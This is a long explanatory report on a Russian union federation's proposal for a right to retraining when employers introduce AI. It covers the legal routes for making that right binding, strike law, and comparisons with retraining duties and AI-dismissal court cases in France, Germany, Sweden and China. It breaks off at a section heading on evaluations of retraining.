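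The risk of losing trained staff is a more serious objection. It is a reason to share the cost, perhaps through a fund that all employers in an industry pay into, so that a company that hires a trained clerk from a competitor has also helped pay for such training. Panesh's suggestion of using social insurance money would partly do this. Samylin's programme goes further and moves the cost from employers to taxpayers.

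### SOTSPROF asks for more

In proposals published on 5 December, SOTSPROF, a union association outside the federation, called for job guarantees as well as retraining (Псковская Лента Новостей, *Профсоюзы СОЦПРОФ призвали защитить работников при внедрении искусственного интеллекта*, 2026). Its chair, Sergei Vostretsov, was commenting on the Labour Ministry's estimates, not on Chernogaev's demand. He wrote that the phrase "technical possibility" covers accountants, lawyers, office staff and mid-level specialists who may see their work shrink or have to retrain in a hurry.

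Vostretsov wants employers to tell staff about new technology in advance and assess its consequences for each workplace, with unions taking part before the decision is made. This process would start earlier than in Chernogaev's version, which matters for what a union can achieve. Before the invoice company signs a contract for its AI system, a union could still argue for a slower rollout, or for software that helps the clerks rather than replacing them. Afterwards the company has spent the money and will want the savings. The information rights in Article 53 of the Labour Code do not require the employer to wait for the union's views.

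He also proposed that companies spend their savings from automation on training and on creating new, decently paid jobs. In the invoice example, retraining all 25 clerks at 60,000 roubles each would cost 1.5 million roubles, less than the company's monthly saving on wages. Creating 25 new jobs at the same wage would use up the entire saving, so the company would have little reason to automate unless it expected to grow.

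The job guarantees are the hardest part of the proposal to assess, because Vostretsov did not say what they would include. Guaranteeing everyone's job for a year after a new system arrives would delay layoffs modestly, much like Panesh's cap, while a permanent guarantee would be far stronger than anything the federation has asked for and could lead employers to hire fewer people. He said SOTSPROF was ready to help draft the measures and would press for a law.

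## How could the demand become binding?

A right to retraining could become binding through a collective agreement at one employer, a sectoral agreement, the General Agreement or an amendment to the Labour Code. A collective agreement is the quickest route, and the state railway company's already includes a weak version of the right. Only an amendment would cover every employee in the country, but the federation cannot submit one itself.

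| Route | Who negotiates | Whom it binds | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective agreement | A union and one employer | That employer, towards all its staff | About three months of talks, for a term of up to three years |
| Sectoral agreement | An industry's union and its employers' association | The association's members, and other employers that do not refuse in time | No fixed limit on talks, for a term of up to three years |
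| General Agreement | Unions, employers' associations and the government | The three parties that sign it | One round of talks every three years |
| Labour Code amendment | Parliament decides, after the Tripartite Commission gives its view | Every employer | Six months or more, with no expiry date |

### A collective agreement at one employer

An employer must start talks within seven days of receiving a union's written proposal. In his July interview with Российская газета, Chernogaev said a workplace union can conclude a collective agreement once more than half the staff have joined. A smaller union can bargain too if the workers first choose it by secret ballot to represent them.

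The employer does not have to accept any particular clause. If the two sides still disagree after three months, they must sign the terms they have agreed on and list the rest in a record of disagreements. The signed agreement could therefore cover holiday pay but leave out the right to retraining that the union asked for.

Once signed, the agreement covers all staff, including those outside the union. The fine for breaking it is small, but workers can also sue for anything promised in it, and they are more likely to win if the promise is precise.

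Russian Railways, which employs around 700,000 people, shows the difference that precision makes. Clause 4.19 of РЖД's *Коллективный договор открытого акционерного общества «Российские железные дороги» на 2026–2028 годы* applies when the company needs fewer people because it has improved its technology, changed its management structure or revised its work norms. The company must then reduce numbers "first of all" by

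- leaving posts empty as people go, and temporarily limiting recruitment;
- training staff;
- using temporary and seasonal work;
- putting people on part-time hours as a temporary alternative to dismissal;
- moving people to lower-paid permanent jobs and topping up their pay to the old average for three months.

It must consult the union before taking these steps.

Suppose software takes over most of the work of a freight clerk who earns 80,000 roubles a month, and the only vacancy pays 50,000. If she accepts it, the railway owes her an extra 30,000 a month for three months. The Labour Code does not require this payment when a worker changes jobs to avoid redundancy.

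However, she could not insist on a course. Clause 4.19 applies only "where necessary", and training is one of five measures from which the company chooses. If the company decides to cut her post, it has to offer her only the vacancies that the code requires. All spending under the agreement must stay within the company's financial plan, which gives managers a reason to offer less in a bad year.

The same agreement makes a much firmer promise to workers directly involved in moving trains. Under clause 4.13, those who fail their medical examination receive their basic pay while they train, for up to six months. The clause defines who qualifies, what triggers the payment, how much it is and when it stops. A union that wanted an enforceable AI clause could copy most of it, replacing the failed medical with the introduction of a system that changes the worker's duties.

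The railway also holds regular technical classes in working hours at normal pay. If it used them to teach staff a new AI system, it would already be doing much of what Chernogaev asked for. But few employers have a majority union and a workforce of this size, and small firms, which usually have no collective agreement, would be unaffected.

A retraining clause has to describe in general terms what triggers the right, because a list of particular systems would be out of date long before a three-year agreement expired. Chernogaev told Rossiyskaya Gazeta in October that a new technology can now affect workers within weeks, where it once took years.

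### A sectoral agreement

A sectoral agreement binds every member of the employers' association that signed it, including members that leave during its term. The labour minister may also publish an invitation for employers outside the association to join a federal agreement, and any that do not send a written refusal with reasons within 30 days count as having joined.

This is the best way to reach firms whose staff are too weak to bargain, as long as those firms do not refuse. Refusals seem to be a problem. In the current General Agreement, the national parties promised to discuss what should count as a reasoned refusal and to tell the parties to sectoral agreements which organisations had refused.

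A training duty would fit naturally into existing sectoral agreements. *Отраслевое соглашение по агропромышленному комплексу Российской Федерации на 2024–2026 годы*, which covers farming and food production, has one chapter on developing the workforce and another on employment. The workforce chapter is about two pages long, compared with six for health and safety.

Employers have a reason to prefer this route to a collective agreement, because they can more easily accept the risk of losing trained clerks to a competitor that also has to train its own.

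The weakness of sectoral agreements is that AI affects occupations more than industries. Accounts clerks work in almost every industry, so a clerk at a mining company might have a right to training while one at an insurer, doing the same job with the same software, had none. Enforcement is also no stronger than for a collective agreement, because violations carry the same small fine.

### The General Agreement

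The General Agreement for 2024–2026 mentions AI once, in clause 3.2, according to a copy on a school's website. In that clause, the parties commit to developing education that gives the workforce the skills the economy needs, taking into account how digital technologies, "including artificial intelligence", affect the labour market.

The parties treat retraining as an aim of public policy. They want continuous professional development, courses in occupations that are in demand, wider use of the best company training schemes, and retraining for people who struggle to find work, such as young people and women with children. None of this obliges an employer to train anyone. Elsewhere they call for higher productivity through new technology and equipment, but do not link that to training the people who will use it.

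Stronger wording in the General Agreement would still give a worker little basis for a court claim, because the agreement sets principles and commits its three parties to joint action. The parties are still discussing whether the law should penalise failure to carry out decisions made in three-party bargaining.

Talks between unions, employers and government can produce more exact terms. РБК's *Минимальный размер зарплаты в Москве с 1 января 2027 года составит 43 107 рублей* (2026) reports that Moscow's tripartite commission has agreed a minimum wage of 43,107 roubles a month from 1 January 2027. That is about 16,000 roubles above the federal minimum for 2026, and any payroll clerk can check whether an employer is paying it. A retraining clause would need a similarly exact figure, such as a minimum number of paid training hours for each new AI system.

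The General Agreement could matter more as a first step toward a law. Under the 2024–2026 text, each party must, within three months of signing, produce a plan with deadlines and named people, and the government must take the agreement into account when it plans its bills. If the next agreement included a promise to draft a training amendment, the federation could hold the government to it.

The current agreement expires at the end of December 2026. It is unclear how far talks on the 2027–2029 agreement have progressed, and neither a draft nor a signing date appears to be public. The federation's known proposal for it, the "social sovereignty" principle from July, did not mention AI. The parties have signed late before, completing the 2018–2020 agreement at the end of January 2018 and the 2021–2023 agreement at the end of March 2021.

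If the federation misses this round, it might not have to wait until 2030. Under the current rules, any party can propose a change in writing, and talks must begin within a month. The Tripartite Commission must then decide on the change, so employers and the government would both have to agree.

### An amendment to the Labour Code

Russian unions cannot introduce bills, so the federation would need the government, a Duma deputy, a member of the upper house, a regional parliament or the president to introduce one. The bill would then need to pass three readings in the Duma and a vote in the upper house before the president could sign it. Parliament can move fairly fast when the government wants it to. It received a bill on remote work in June 2020, during the pandemic, and the president signed it that December.

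An amendment to the Labour Code would apply to every employer, with or without a union. A company that breaks the code risks a fine of 30,000 to 50,000 roubles for a first offence, ten times the fine for breaking a collective agreement. In many offices that is less than a clerk's monthly wage, so the right to go to court would remain the more serious threat.

The Tripartite Commission receives labour bills before parliament does. Each of its three sides has up to 30 members, and it adopts a decision only if all three sides support it. In August 2026, at a meeting led by Deputy Prime Minister Tatyana Golikova, the sides backed two bills, according to НИА-Федерация's *Эксперт Президентской академии в Санкт-Петербурге о решениях Российской трёхсторонней комиссии* (2026). One would let people prove their pre-2002 work record and earnings without going to court. The other would simplify procedures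 for investment projects worth at least a billion roubles.

The commission's opinion does not bind anyone. If the sides agree, their decision goes to the Duma, and if they disagree, their separate opinions do. The government must consider them when it makes its own decision, but neither it nor parliament has to follow them.

In practice, employers have more influence than this suggests. In the current General Agreement, the unions, employers and government promised to try to ensure that the government submits changes to labour law only when all three agree. This does not give employers a veto, but it gives the government a respectable reason to shelve a bill they dislike. A deputy could introduce a bill without waiting for a common position, and Panesh's proposals would be an obvious starting point. However, a deputy's bill rarely gets far if the government opposes it.

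Combining the routes is therefore easier than relying on one. A few large employers could adopt precise retraining clauses first, which would show what the training costs and how often workers use it. The federation could then ask for a law based on those clauses, and employers would find it harder to argue that the duty was unworkable.

### Does the labour shortage give unions more power?

Chernogaev said in Sochi that employers need workers more than before, and this is his answer to those who refuse. In Российская газета's report on the forum, Alexei Nezhivoi of New Labour turned this into a list of terms for collective agreements, including limits on workload and overtime, higher pay in short-staffed industries, and training.

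Nezhivoi also said that so far, where workers are scarce, those who remain are working harder because there is nobody else to do the work. A shortage makes it easier for a skilled worker to find another job, but it raises standards for everyone only if a union can turn the threat of workers leaving into a common demand.

The labour shortage also helps the unions most where their demand is least controversial. Nezhivoi said factories need people who can run computer-controlled machines and service robots. A factory that cannot hire such people has to train its own, with or without a right to retraining, but a marketing department with 27 applicants for each vacancy does not. If companies cut staff in 2027, as the head of the main employers' association expects, the federation's bargaining position will weaken in the first year of the new General Agreement.

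### What a legal strike requires

A strike is the usual way to put pressure on an employer who will not agree. In Russia, workers at a single employer must go through these steps first:

1. A meeting or conference of the workforce approves the demands and sends them to the employer, who has two working days to reply.
2. If the employer rejects them, the two sides set up a conciliation commission, which normally has three working days to find a settlement.
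3. If it fails, they discuss bringing in a mediator or going to labour arbitration.
4. More than half the workforce attends a strike meeting, or two-thirds of the delegates attend a conference, and at least half of those present vote to strike.
5. The workers' representatives give the employer five working days' written notice.

The deadlines are short, and a well-organised union could finish the procedure in about a month, but following it correctly is difficult. A court can declare a strike illegal because of a procedural mistake, and the strikers must then return to work. At a company with 2,000 staff on different shifts, even assembling a valid meeting is hard, although a union that cannot hold one may collect signatures from more than half the workforce.

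Some workers have no right to strike, including railway staff who move trains or serve passengers and freight customers. Much of the workforce covered by the Russian Railways agreement therefore could not strike to improve clause 4.19.

The law also limits what workers can strike over. They may strike over the terms of a collective agreement, including a training clause, because that is a dispute with their employer, but not to make parliament change the Labour Code. The federation therefore has to rely on lobbying and public campaigns to get the Code amended.

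Official statistics have shown only a handful of legal strikes in Russia in most years since the mid-2000s. Independent researchers counted hundreds of labour protests a year in the 2010s, but their figures include rallies, hunger strikes and unofficial stoppages. Workers mostly protest outside the procedure unions must follow to strike legally, so an employer who refuses a retraining clause has little reason to expect a legal strike.

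### Is the federation too close to the state?

Critics have long argued that the federation would not press employers or the government hard even if it could. Sarah Ashwin and Simon Clarke, in *Russian Trade Unions and Industrial Relations in Transition* (2003), found that the unions had survived the end of the Soviet system by keeping their ties with managers and the state, and had done little to build their ability to mobilise members.

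Parts of the General Agreement support this view. The parties undertake to provide some federal budget money for two union universities, the Academy of Labour and Social Relations in Moscow and the University of the Humanities and Social Sciences in St Petersburg. They also help employers transfer members' dues when they pay wages, and state media give the union side free airtime and newspaper space on request. An organisation that depends on employers to pass on its dues and on the government for part of its universities' funding has something to lose in a serious conflict with either. However, collecting dues through the payroll is common in other countries and need not make a union timid.

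In July, Chernogaev said a good union leader should speak the language of both workers and employers, and should understand the company's situation so that workers' hopes and requests match reality. This cooperative approach could produce sensible compromises on training, but it could also mean persuading members to expect less.

The federation's court record, as Chernogaev describes it, counts in its favour. He told Российская газета that the federation's legal inspectors had taken part in more than 5,000 cases, that courts had granted 85 per cent of the claims in full or in part, and that 101 members had got their jobs back. He did not say what period these figures cover. He added that most complaints never reach court because employers put things right during the union's inspection, and that branch managers sometimes ask the union to sue because their own head office ignores them.

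This helps the people involved, but 101 reinstatements is a small number for a federation of this size. The figures also come from the federation itself and count partial wins as successes. More importantly, they show that it can enforce existing rights, which is different from winning a new one. The 2018 pension dispute was a test of the latter. The federation publicly opposed raising the pension age and organised protests, but parliament raised it that autumn anyway.

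If the federation is better at enforcing rights than at winning them, the wording of the retraining right matters a great deal, because its inspectors could do very little with a promise to promote continuous professional development. They could do much more with a rule that sets hours, pay and a deadline.

### Who would stay outside

All four routes mainly protect employees. The Labour Code does not cover people working under civil-law contracts, and a collective agreement covers only the employer's own staff. More than ten million Russians are registered as self-employed, although many of them also have ordinary jobs. A courier who works through an app, or a freelance translator whose client switches to AI, would have no employer to ask for retraining.

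Chernogaev wants such people to have basic protections, including social insurance and the right to bargain, but the list of protections he gave in October left out training. He told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the federation was planning a digital service where people could take courses, get legal advice and report violations, but union courses would not oblige platforms to provide training.

The General Agreement offers these workers even less. The parties promised only to consult on labour rights for people in non-standard work, on unemployment benefit for the self-employed, and on extending collective bargaining to everyone, whatever their form of employment.

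Some people on civil-law contracts could gain a right to retraining through the courts. A judge can rule that such a contract is really an employment contract, and the Labour Code resolves serious doubts in the worker's favour. A designer who has spent three years at a company's desk, on its schedule and under its managers, might qualify, but she would first have to sue the company she depends on for work.

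Employees of contractors have a different problem, because the company that introduces AI may not be their employer. Suppose a bank pays an outside firm to answer its customers' calls, then installs a chatbot and ends the contract. The operators have full rights under the Labour Code as employees of the outside firm, but that firm did not introduce any AI. Under Chernogaev's wording, neither company would clearly owe them training. A right that applied only to a company's own staff could encourage companies to outsource work before automating it. To prevent that, the rule would have to make the company that introduces the technology share the cost of retraining its contractors' staff.

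## How do other countries oblige employers to retrain?

France and Germany oblige employers to consider training before they dismiss someone whose job no longer exists, and a court can rule against an employer that skips this step. Sweden gives employers more freedom to cut jobs and instead pays workers to study. In China, judges have started asking whether an employer that replaced someone with AI could have retrained that person or moved them to another job. None of the four countries makes employers keep jobs that technology has made unnecessary.

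### France: a duty that starts before anyone loses a job

Chernogaev did not say how large a change must be to trigger his proposed right to retraining. French law avoids this problem because the employer's duty applies throughout the employment contract, so a clerk does not have to prove that a software update counts as "new equipment". *Article L6321-1 of the French Labour Code*, in French Business Law's English translation, requires employers to adapt employees to their jobs and make sure they remain capable of holding a job as technology changes.

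French law is vague about the employer's duty to train, but courts award damages when employers breach it. In 2010 the Court of Cassation, the highest court for labour disputes, heard a claim from workers who had received no training in all their years with one company. An appeal court had rejected the claim because the workers had not shown a specific failure by the employer. The Court of Cassation held that the absence of any training was enough to prove a breach. In a 2013 case, it rejected the argument that the worker's passivity excused the employer.

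However, employees can get damages only after they have gone without training. A clerk who has had no course in ten years has a good claim, but cannot use this article to get a course within days of being given a new AI system.

A second rule applies when the employer wants to cut jobs. French Business Law's *Article L1233-3 of the French Labour Code* lists technological change as a lawful reason for dismissal, separately from economic difficulties, so a profitable company can rely on it. French Business Law's *Article L1233-4 of the French Labour Code* allows dismissal for economic reasons, including technological change, only after the employer has made every effort to train and adapt the worker, and only if it cannot redeploy them. These conditions are stricter than Russia's, so workers are better protected in France, even though Russian officials have reassured workers that AI is not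 among the grounds for dismissal in Russia's Labour Code.

A court hearing a claim against such a dismissal looks at

1. whether the employer really abolished or transformed the job because of the new technology, or changed an essential term that the worker refused;
2. whether it had trained the worker to keep up with the job;
3. whether the company, or another company in its group in France, had an available job that the worker could do, if necessary after a short course;
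4. whether it made precise written offers of such jobs.

Russian law lacks the third step. The employer must first offer jobs of the same category and pay. If there are none, it must look at jobs the worker could do after training, according to the French government guide *Dismissal for economic reasons* (Service-Public, last checked February 2026). It may also offer a lower-ranking job if the worker agrees. The duty applies to companies of every size. *Licenciement économique* (Michelet, 2022) likewise notes that an employer planning a dismissal must offer a post even if the worker needs some adaptation to fill it.

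The employer only has to provide short training that prepares someone for the new post, not initial training for a different occupation. An invoice clerk could expect a few weeks of training on payroll software but not a degree in tax law. The guide sets no maximum number of hours, so courts decide the cases in between.

An employer that fails the test usually has to pay compensation. If a dismissal lacks a "real and serious cause", a worker with ten years' service is entitled to between three and ten months' pay in all but the smallest firms, and gets the job back only if both sides agree. Companies with at least 1,000 staff must also offer redeployment leave, with any training needed for a new job, to everyone they plan to dismiss for economic reasons, and French Business Law's *Article L1233-71* requires the employer to pay for it. This comes closer to retraining for a new occupation,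 but most employees of small firms are not entitled to it.

### Germany: how much retraining is reasonable?

German employers must also consider training, and the penalty for ignoring it is harsher because the dismissal is void. Under the *Kündigungsschutzgesetz (KSchG)*, the Dismissal Protection Act, as published by the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, a dismissal is "socially unjustified" if the worker could have stayed after reasonable retraining or further training and had agreed to it. The act covers people with more than six months' service, except in very small firms. The employer must prove the facts that made the dismissal necessary. If the worker doesn't sue within three weeks, even a badly flawed dismissal normally stands.

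The rule grew out of a 1968 Federal Labour Court case about an airline captain whose employer had retired an outdated type of aircraft. His contract did not tie him to that type, and the court held that the airline had to prepare him to fly modern ones. Parliament wrote retraining into the law a few years later.

A 1991 judgment, published as Haufe's *Personenbedingte Kündigung*, shows the limits of the duty. A laboratory worker with 18 years' service had developed an allergy to chemicals she handled. The company doctor recommended office work, and she asked her employer to retrain her as an office assistant, which would have taken about two years. Two lower courts agreed with her, partly because the company took on 9 to 13 trainee office assistants a year.

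The Federal Labour Court disagreed. It held that a suitable post must be vacant when the training ends, or that the employer must be able to foresee such a vacancy with sufficient certainty when it gives notice. The employer does not have to create a post or rearrange its staffing plans around one person. The company's apprentice training did not prove that there would be a job, because the company trained apprentices for its whole group and did not have to keep them afterwards.

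The case was about illness, but the same sentence of the act applies to job cuts. The court deliberately did not decide how long or expensive a course can be before it becomes unreasonable. A Russian law that used the word "reasonable" would leave the same question unsettled, so a fixed limit, such as three months, would be easier to apply.

Most German dismissal suits end in a settlement, so the retraining rule is probably more useful to workers as a bargaining tool than as a way to get their jobs back. If a worker wins but can't reasonably be expected to stay, the court can end the employment and award up to 12 months' pay, or up to 18 for some older workers with long service.

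### The works council's say and the public subsidy

The closest foreign equivalent to what Chernogaev described is a German rule for workers who keep their jobs. Many larger German companies have a works council, which is elected by all staff and legally separate from the unions. Section 97(2) of the Works Constitution Act, as reproduced by the metalworkers' union IG Metall, gives the council a say in introducing training when an employer plans or carries out measures that change people's tasks so much that their skills are no longer sufficient. If the council and the employer cannot agree, a conciliation board decides, and its decision takes the place of an agreement.

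The trigger is more useful than "new equipment" because it depends on how the work changes. An AI system that moves typists from typing to checking would probably count, while a replacement forklift that drives like the old one would not. The council can also act at the planning stage, when a Russian union can only ask for information and make proposals.

Most German companies, especially small ones, have no works council, so their staff cannot use section 97(2). *Qualifizieren für die Transformation* (Arpaci and Tolke, 2026), a working paper from the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, argues that collective agreements also need to cover more workers before the newer training instruments can have an effect everywhere. It adds that German unions can strike over nearly all the training terms they might want in such agreements.

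The state shares the cost of longer courses. The federal employment agency can pay part of the fees and part of the wages for hours that employees spend studying. In a leaflet for employers, Agentur für Arbeit Schweinfurt (2026), a local branch of the agency, gives rates that fall as firms get larger:

| Staff | Share of course fees | Share of wages during training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 100% | 75% |
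| 50 to 499 | 50% | 50% |
| 500 or more | 25% | 25% |

The Bundesagentur für Arbeit may cover the full fees for workers over 45 and severely disabled workers, at least in firms below the top size band. The course must teach skills that are useful on the general labour market, so a short session on one company's software doesn't qualify. It must also last more than 120 teaching units, according to a leaflet from the agency's Regensburg branch. Nobody has a right to the money, because the agency decides each case at its discretion.

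A second scheme, the "qualification allowance", is for people whose jobs are at risk from structural change but who could stay with the same employer after training. According to Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Qualifizierungsgeld*, a considerable part of the workforce must need training, and, except in the smallest firms, the employer must have signed a works agreement or collective agreement about it. Under the agency's guidance, *Fachliche Weisungen Qualifizierungsgeld* (2024), the allowance replaces part of the wages and the employer pays for the course. The scheme still seems to be running, because the agency's *Weisung 202607017* (2026), an instruction in force since 1 December, refers to that guidance.

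Under the agreement requirement, an employer that wants public money has to negotiate with its staff first. This gives a union some power even in a company where it could never organise a strike.

### Sweden: a right that belongs to the worker

Since a reform in 2022, experienced workers in Sweden have had a portable right to retraining. They can take leave to study for up to 44 weeks full-time, or longer part-time, and the state pays them a grant worth 80 per cent of lost pay, up to a ceiling. Applicants must be at least 27 and not close to retirement, and must have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years, including some recent work. The course must strengthen their position in the labour market, taking into account what employers need.

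In Sweden, employers' main duty is to give employees time off to study and to take them back afterwards. Under the Study Leave Act of 1974, employees with at least six months' service can take leave for a course of their choice. The employer may postpone the leave but cannot refuse it outright, and an employer that breaks the act may have to pay damages.

Unions and employers' associations run transition organisations, which offer advice, coaching and sometimes short courses, and can top up the state grant. Employers covered by a collective agreement fund these organisations with a percentage of their wage bill. A public body provides basic support to people whose employers have no such agreement. Both the organisations and the public body help people who still have a job, so a clerk who expects AI to take over her work can get support before she receives a redundancy notice.

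Contractors' staff have the same claim to the Swedish grant as anyone else, because it does not depend on who introduced the technology. People who lose their jobs for other reasons, such as high interest rates, have the same claim.

In the national bargain behind Sweden's 2022 reform, unions accepted looser dismissal rules in return for support for retraining, including more freedom for employers to exempt key staff from the "last in, first out" rule. Swedish employers cutting jobs must still look for other work for those affected, but they do not have to retrain them for jobs they are not qualified for. The Russian union federation has not offered employers anything in return for a right to retraining, and it has little to offer because redundancies in Russia are already fairly cheap.

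The grant is also not guaranteed, because the study support agency can award grants only while its annual budget lasts. In the first years, many applicants waited so long for a decision that their courses had already begun. A worker with a firm right to study leave may therefore still be unable to afford it. The scheme would also do little for a 24-year-old who has just lost a first office job.

### China: can an employer rely on AI as the reason?

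China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract when a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes it impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. In several cases that Chinese authorities published in 2025 and 2026, employers argued that AI was such a change, and most of them lost.

The case most similar to that of the invoice clerks comes from Yantai, a port city in eastern China. A cashier surnamed Kang had worked for a company since 2015. In September 2024 the company proposed abolishing Kang's post because its finance system was becoming "intelligent". It had already decided that Kang was unsuitable for its vacancies, without trying a transfer or any training. It ended the contract with ordinary severance and pay in place of notice.

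The court ruled the dismissal unlawful, the local news site 水母网 reported on 21 November in *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026). The company's documents showed that it had made a business decision, but did not prove that the new technology made it necessary to abolish the post. Others in the finance department were still working as before. The talks were not genuine either, because the company had told Kang that a transfer would not go ahead. The company's own union had objected in writing.

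Statutory severance in China is normally a month's pay for each year of service, and an employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes double. The court deducted what the company had already paid and awarded Kang another 78,000 yuan, probably about nine months' wages.

Judges and arbitrators elsewhere relied more on the idea that adopting AI is the employer's own choice. In a case that Beijing's labour authority published in December 2025, a mapping company switched to automated data collection and dismissed a man who had collected map data by hand since 2009. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the arbitrators found that the switch was a foreseeable business decision, so the company could not make its employee bear the risk, and two courts agreed.

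A technology company in Hangzhou dismissed a quality supervisor named Zhou after AI took over his checks and he refused a lower post that cut his monthly pay from 25,000 yuan to 15,000. The court held that an offer with such a large pay cut was not reasonable and that AI was not a "major change" comparable to a merger or relocation, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). The court also said the company's reasons did not include "business downsizing or operational difficulties", as translated in OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* puts the award at more than 260,000 yuan.

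Training matters most in a Guangzhou ruling against a company that abolished a graphic designer's post while creating a broader design post. 赵 (2026), in *岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！广州法院判了*, reported the appeal court judge's explanation that a contract is impossible to perform only if the old function has permanently gone and reasonable efforts, such as training or a transfer, could not save the job. The company could not show that it had offered either, and had to pay about 35,000 yuan more. In the Beijing case, training appeared mainly as advice. The arbitrators said employers should first consider new terms, skills training or an internal transfer, according to 环球网's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇* (2025).

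Courts can uphold a dismissal when the employer has made a serious effort to retrain the worker and keep him on. L&E Global's *China* (2026) describes a retail company in Shanghai that introduced software to do much of a data analyst's work and abolished his post in 2017. The company repeatedly offered him a job in store management at the same rank and pay, with training, but he refused each time. It dismissed him, and the court ruled in its favour. The software was an ordinary business management system, not AI. Shanghai's courts are also somewhat more lenient to employers than courts elsewhere in China, so a company outside the city could not count on the same result.

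The Chinese rulings concern individual dismissals under one paragraph of the law, so they are narrower than headlines about a ban on AI dismissals suggest. Another article permits collective redundancies after "major technological innovation" if the employer still needs to cut staff after changing contracts. It applies to cuts of at least 20 people or a tenth of the workforce, and the employer must consult the staff or their union and report to the labour authorities. A company replacing 25 clerks would use that article and may find the dismissals easier to defend than if it had replaced only one.

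Chinese law has a firm training rule for a different situation, in which an employer wants to dismiss someone as unable to do the job. The employer may do so only if that person still can't do it after training or a transfer. Russian law has no such express condition for dismissing workers who fail an assessment.

### How the four systems differ

| | What triggers the duty | Who pays | What the worker gets | What happens if the employer breaks it |
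|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Employment itself, and any planned economic dismissal | The employer | Training to keep up with the job, and short courses for available posts | Damages, and usually no return to the job |
| Germany | A planned dismissal, or a change in tasks that makes skills insufficient | The employer, often with a public subsidy | Reasonable retraining for a post that is or will be vacant | The dismissal is void; a conciliation board can settle a dispute over training |
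| Sweden | The worker's decision to study | The state, plus funds that employers pay into | Leave, a grant and advice | Damages for refusing leave |
| China | A planned dismissal because the contract can no longer be performed | The employer | Genuine talks about new terms; some courts also look for training | Double severance, or the job back if the worker wants it and this is still possible |

Chernogaev's wording is closest to the French duty to adapt workers and the German rule on changed tasks, which both protect people who stay. The Swedish grant would be the best model for people who leave, but it needs a large public budget and is very different from the duty that the Russian union federation wants to place on employers that introduce AI.

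### The 40 invoice clerks under French and German law

Suppose the company that wants to cut 25 of its 40 invoice clerks were subject to French or German rules but still paid Russian wages. Under Russian law, it only has to offer those 25 clerks the six of its nine vacancies that are local and suit their existing qualifications.

In both France and Germany, the two clerical jobs at the branch in another city would count too. If clerks filled all eight posts, 17 would still leave. None of them could insist on training as a tax manager. Under French rules the training would take far too long, and under German rules the job would be a promotion, which employers do not have to offer to avoid a dismissal.

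Suppose a payroll specialist will retire in four months, and a clerk could learn the job on a three-month course. A German court would probably expect the company to train a clerk, because the company could foresee the vacancy when it gave notice. The French company might not have to, since its search for other posts ends when it notifies the worker of the dismissal. If the post were already vacant, the French company would have to consider a course, although three months may be too long to count as short.

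In Germany, the company would also choose different people to dismiss. German employers must consider length of service, age, dependants and severe disability, while productivity comes first in Russia. German employers may exempt people whose knowledge or performance the business needs, so a clerk who had learned the AI system early would still have an advantage.

In France, a company with at least 50 staff that plans ten or more economic dismissals within 30 days must draw up a job protection plan with redeployment and training measures, and get it approved by the labour authorities. This would be a bigger obstacle to dismissing 25 clerks than any requirement in a Russian redundancy.

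If the French company had its plan approved but did not look properly for other jobs for the remaining 17 clerks, each clerk with ten years' service could win between 240,000 and 800,000 roubles, on top of ordinary severance. The total would be about 4 to 14 million roubles. The company saves two million a month on wages, so even the highest total would equal about seven months' savings. A German company's bill would be less predictable, because clerks who won their cases could return to their jobs and claim the wages they had missed, minus what they had earned elsewhere.

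The 15 clerks who stay would be more certain of getting training. In France, the company would have to train them to keep up with their changed work. In Germany, a works council could insist on negotiating a training plan and take any disagreement to the conciliation board.

Suppose the plan gave each of the 15 a month-long, full-time course in digital accounting that cost 60,000 roubles, plus the month's wages of 80,000. If the German company had 200 staff, the employment agency could pay half of the course fees and wages, cutting the company's cost from 2.1 million roubles to 1.05 million. If it had 45 staff, it would pay only 300,000.

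The German employment agency does not fund courses that a company is legally obliged to provide, according to another leaflet from the Agentur für Arbeit Schweinfurt. If Russia made AI training compulsory and adopted the German subsidy with this condition, employers could not use it for the courses the new law required.

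## Does retraining keep displaced workers employed?

On average, retraining gets only a few more displaced workers in every hundred into a job than would have found one anyway, and usually not until a year or two after the course. The best programmes raise pay more reliably than employment. Researchers have largely not tested whether AI training protects people who still have their jobs, although that is the kind of training that best fits Chernogaev's wording.

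### Two different questions

The right to retraining could help both workers who keep jobs that AI has changed, like 15 of the invoice clerks in the earlier example, and workers who lose their jobs, like the other 25. Evidence about one group is of little use for judging whether retraining helps the other.

A clerk who keeps her job can learn the new system from the help pages, on full pay and with colleagues to ask. A course is worthwhile for her if it helps her learn faster, make fewer mistakes or keep her job in the next round of cuts. A dismissed clerk could spend the same time looking for work, so her course has to teach her enough to impress a new employer and make up for the lost time. Two days of training on the company's invoice software might be all the retained clerk needs but almost useless to the dismissed one.

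### Why trainees look more successful than they are

Suppose 10 of the 25 dismissed clerks take a payroll course. A year later eight of them have jobs, compared with nine of the 15 who did not take it. That is 80 per cent against 60, but some of the 20-point gap may exist because the clerks who enrolled were more determined or had fewer children to look after. If seven of the ten would have found work anyway, the course got one person a job and raised the group's employment rate by 10 points, even though the college could truthfully advertise that 80 per cent of its students found work.

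The bias can also make retraining look less effective than it is, because people with good prospects may take a job before the course begins. Earnings gains after retraining can overstate its effect, because people often enrol just after a temporary fall in income, and some of the later rise would have happened without any training.

Researchers deal with this either by offering training places at random or by comparing each trainee with a similar person who did not train. Random assignment is safer because matching cannot account for differences missing from the records, such as motivation.

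Official figures usually don't show whether retraining keeps displaced workers employed. In the main American public programme, set up under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), 70 per cent of recent participants had a job within a year of leaving. But Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, point out that this figure has no control group. The Russian figures given earlier count only participants and completed courses, not jobs. They show that people want the free courses and often finish them.

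Russian officials could learn more at little cost by comparing applicants who got a place on a course with those who didn't. The Amur region, for example, had not approved every application by July. If it turned some applicants away only because it had run out of places, their later employment would be a reasonable guide to how the successful applicants would have fared without a course. The comparison would be more reliable if officials drew lots for the last places.

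### What 207 evaluations found

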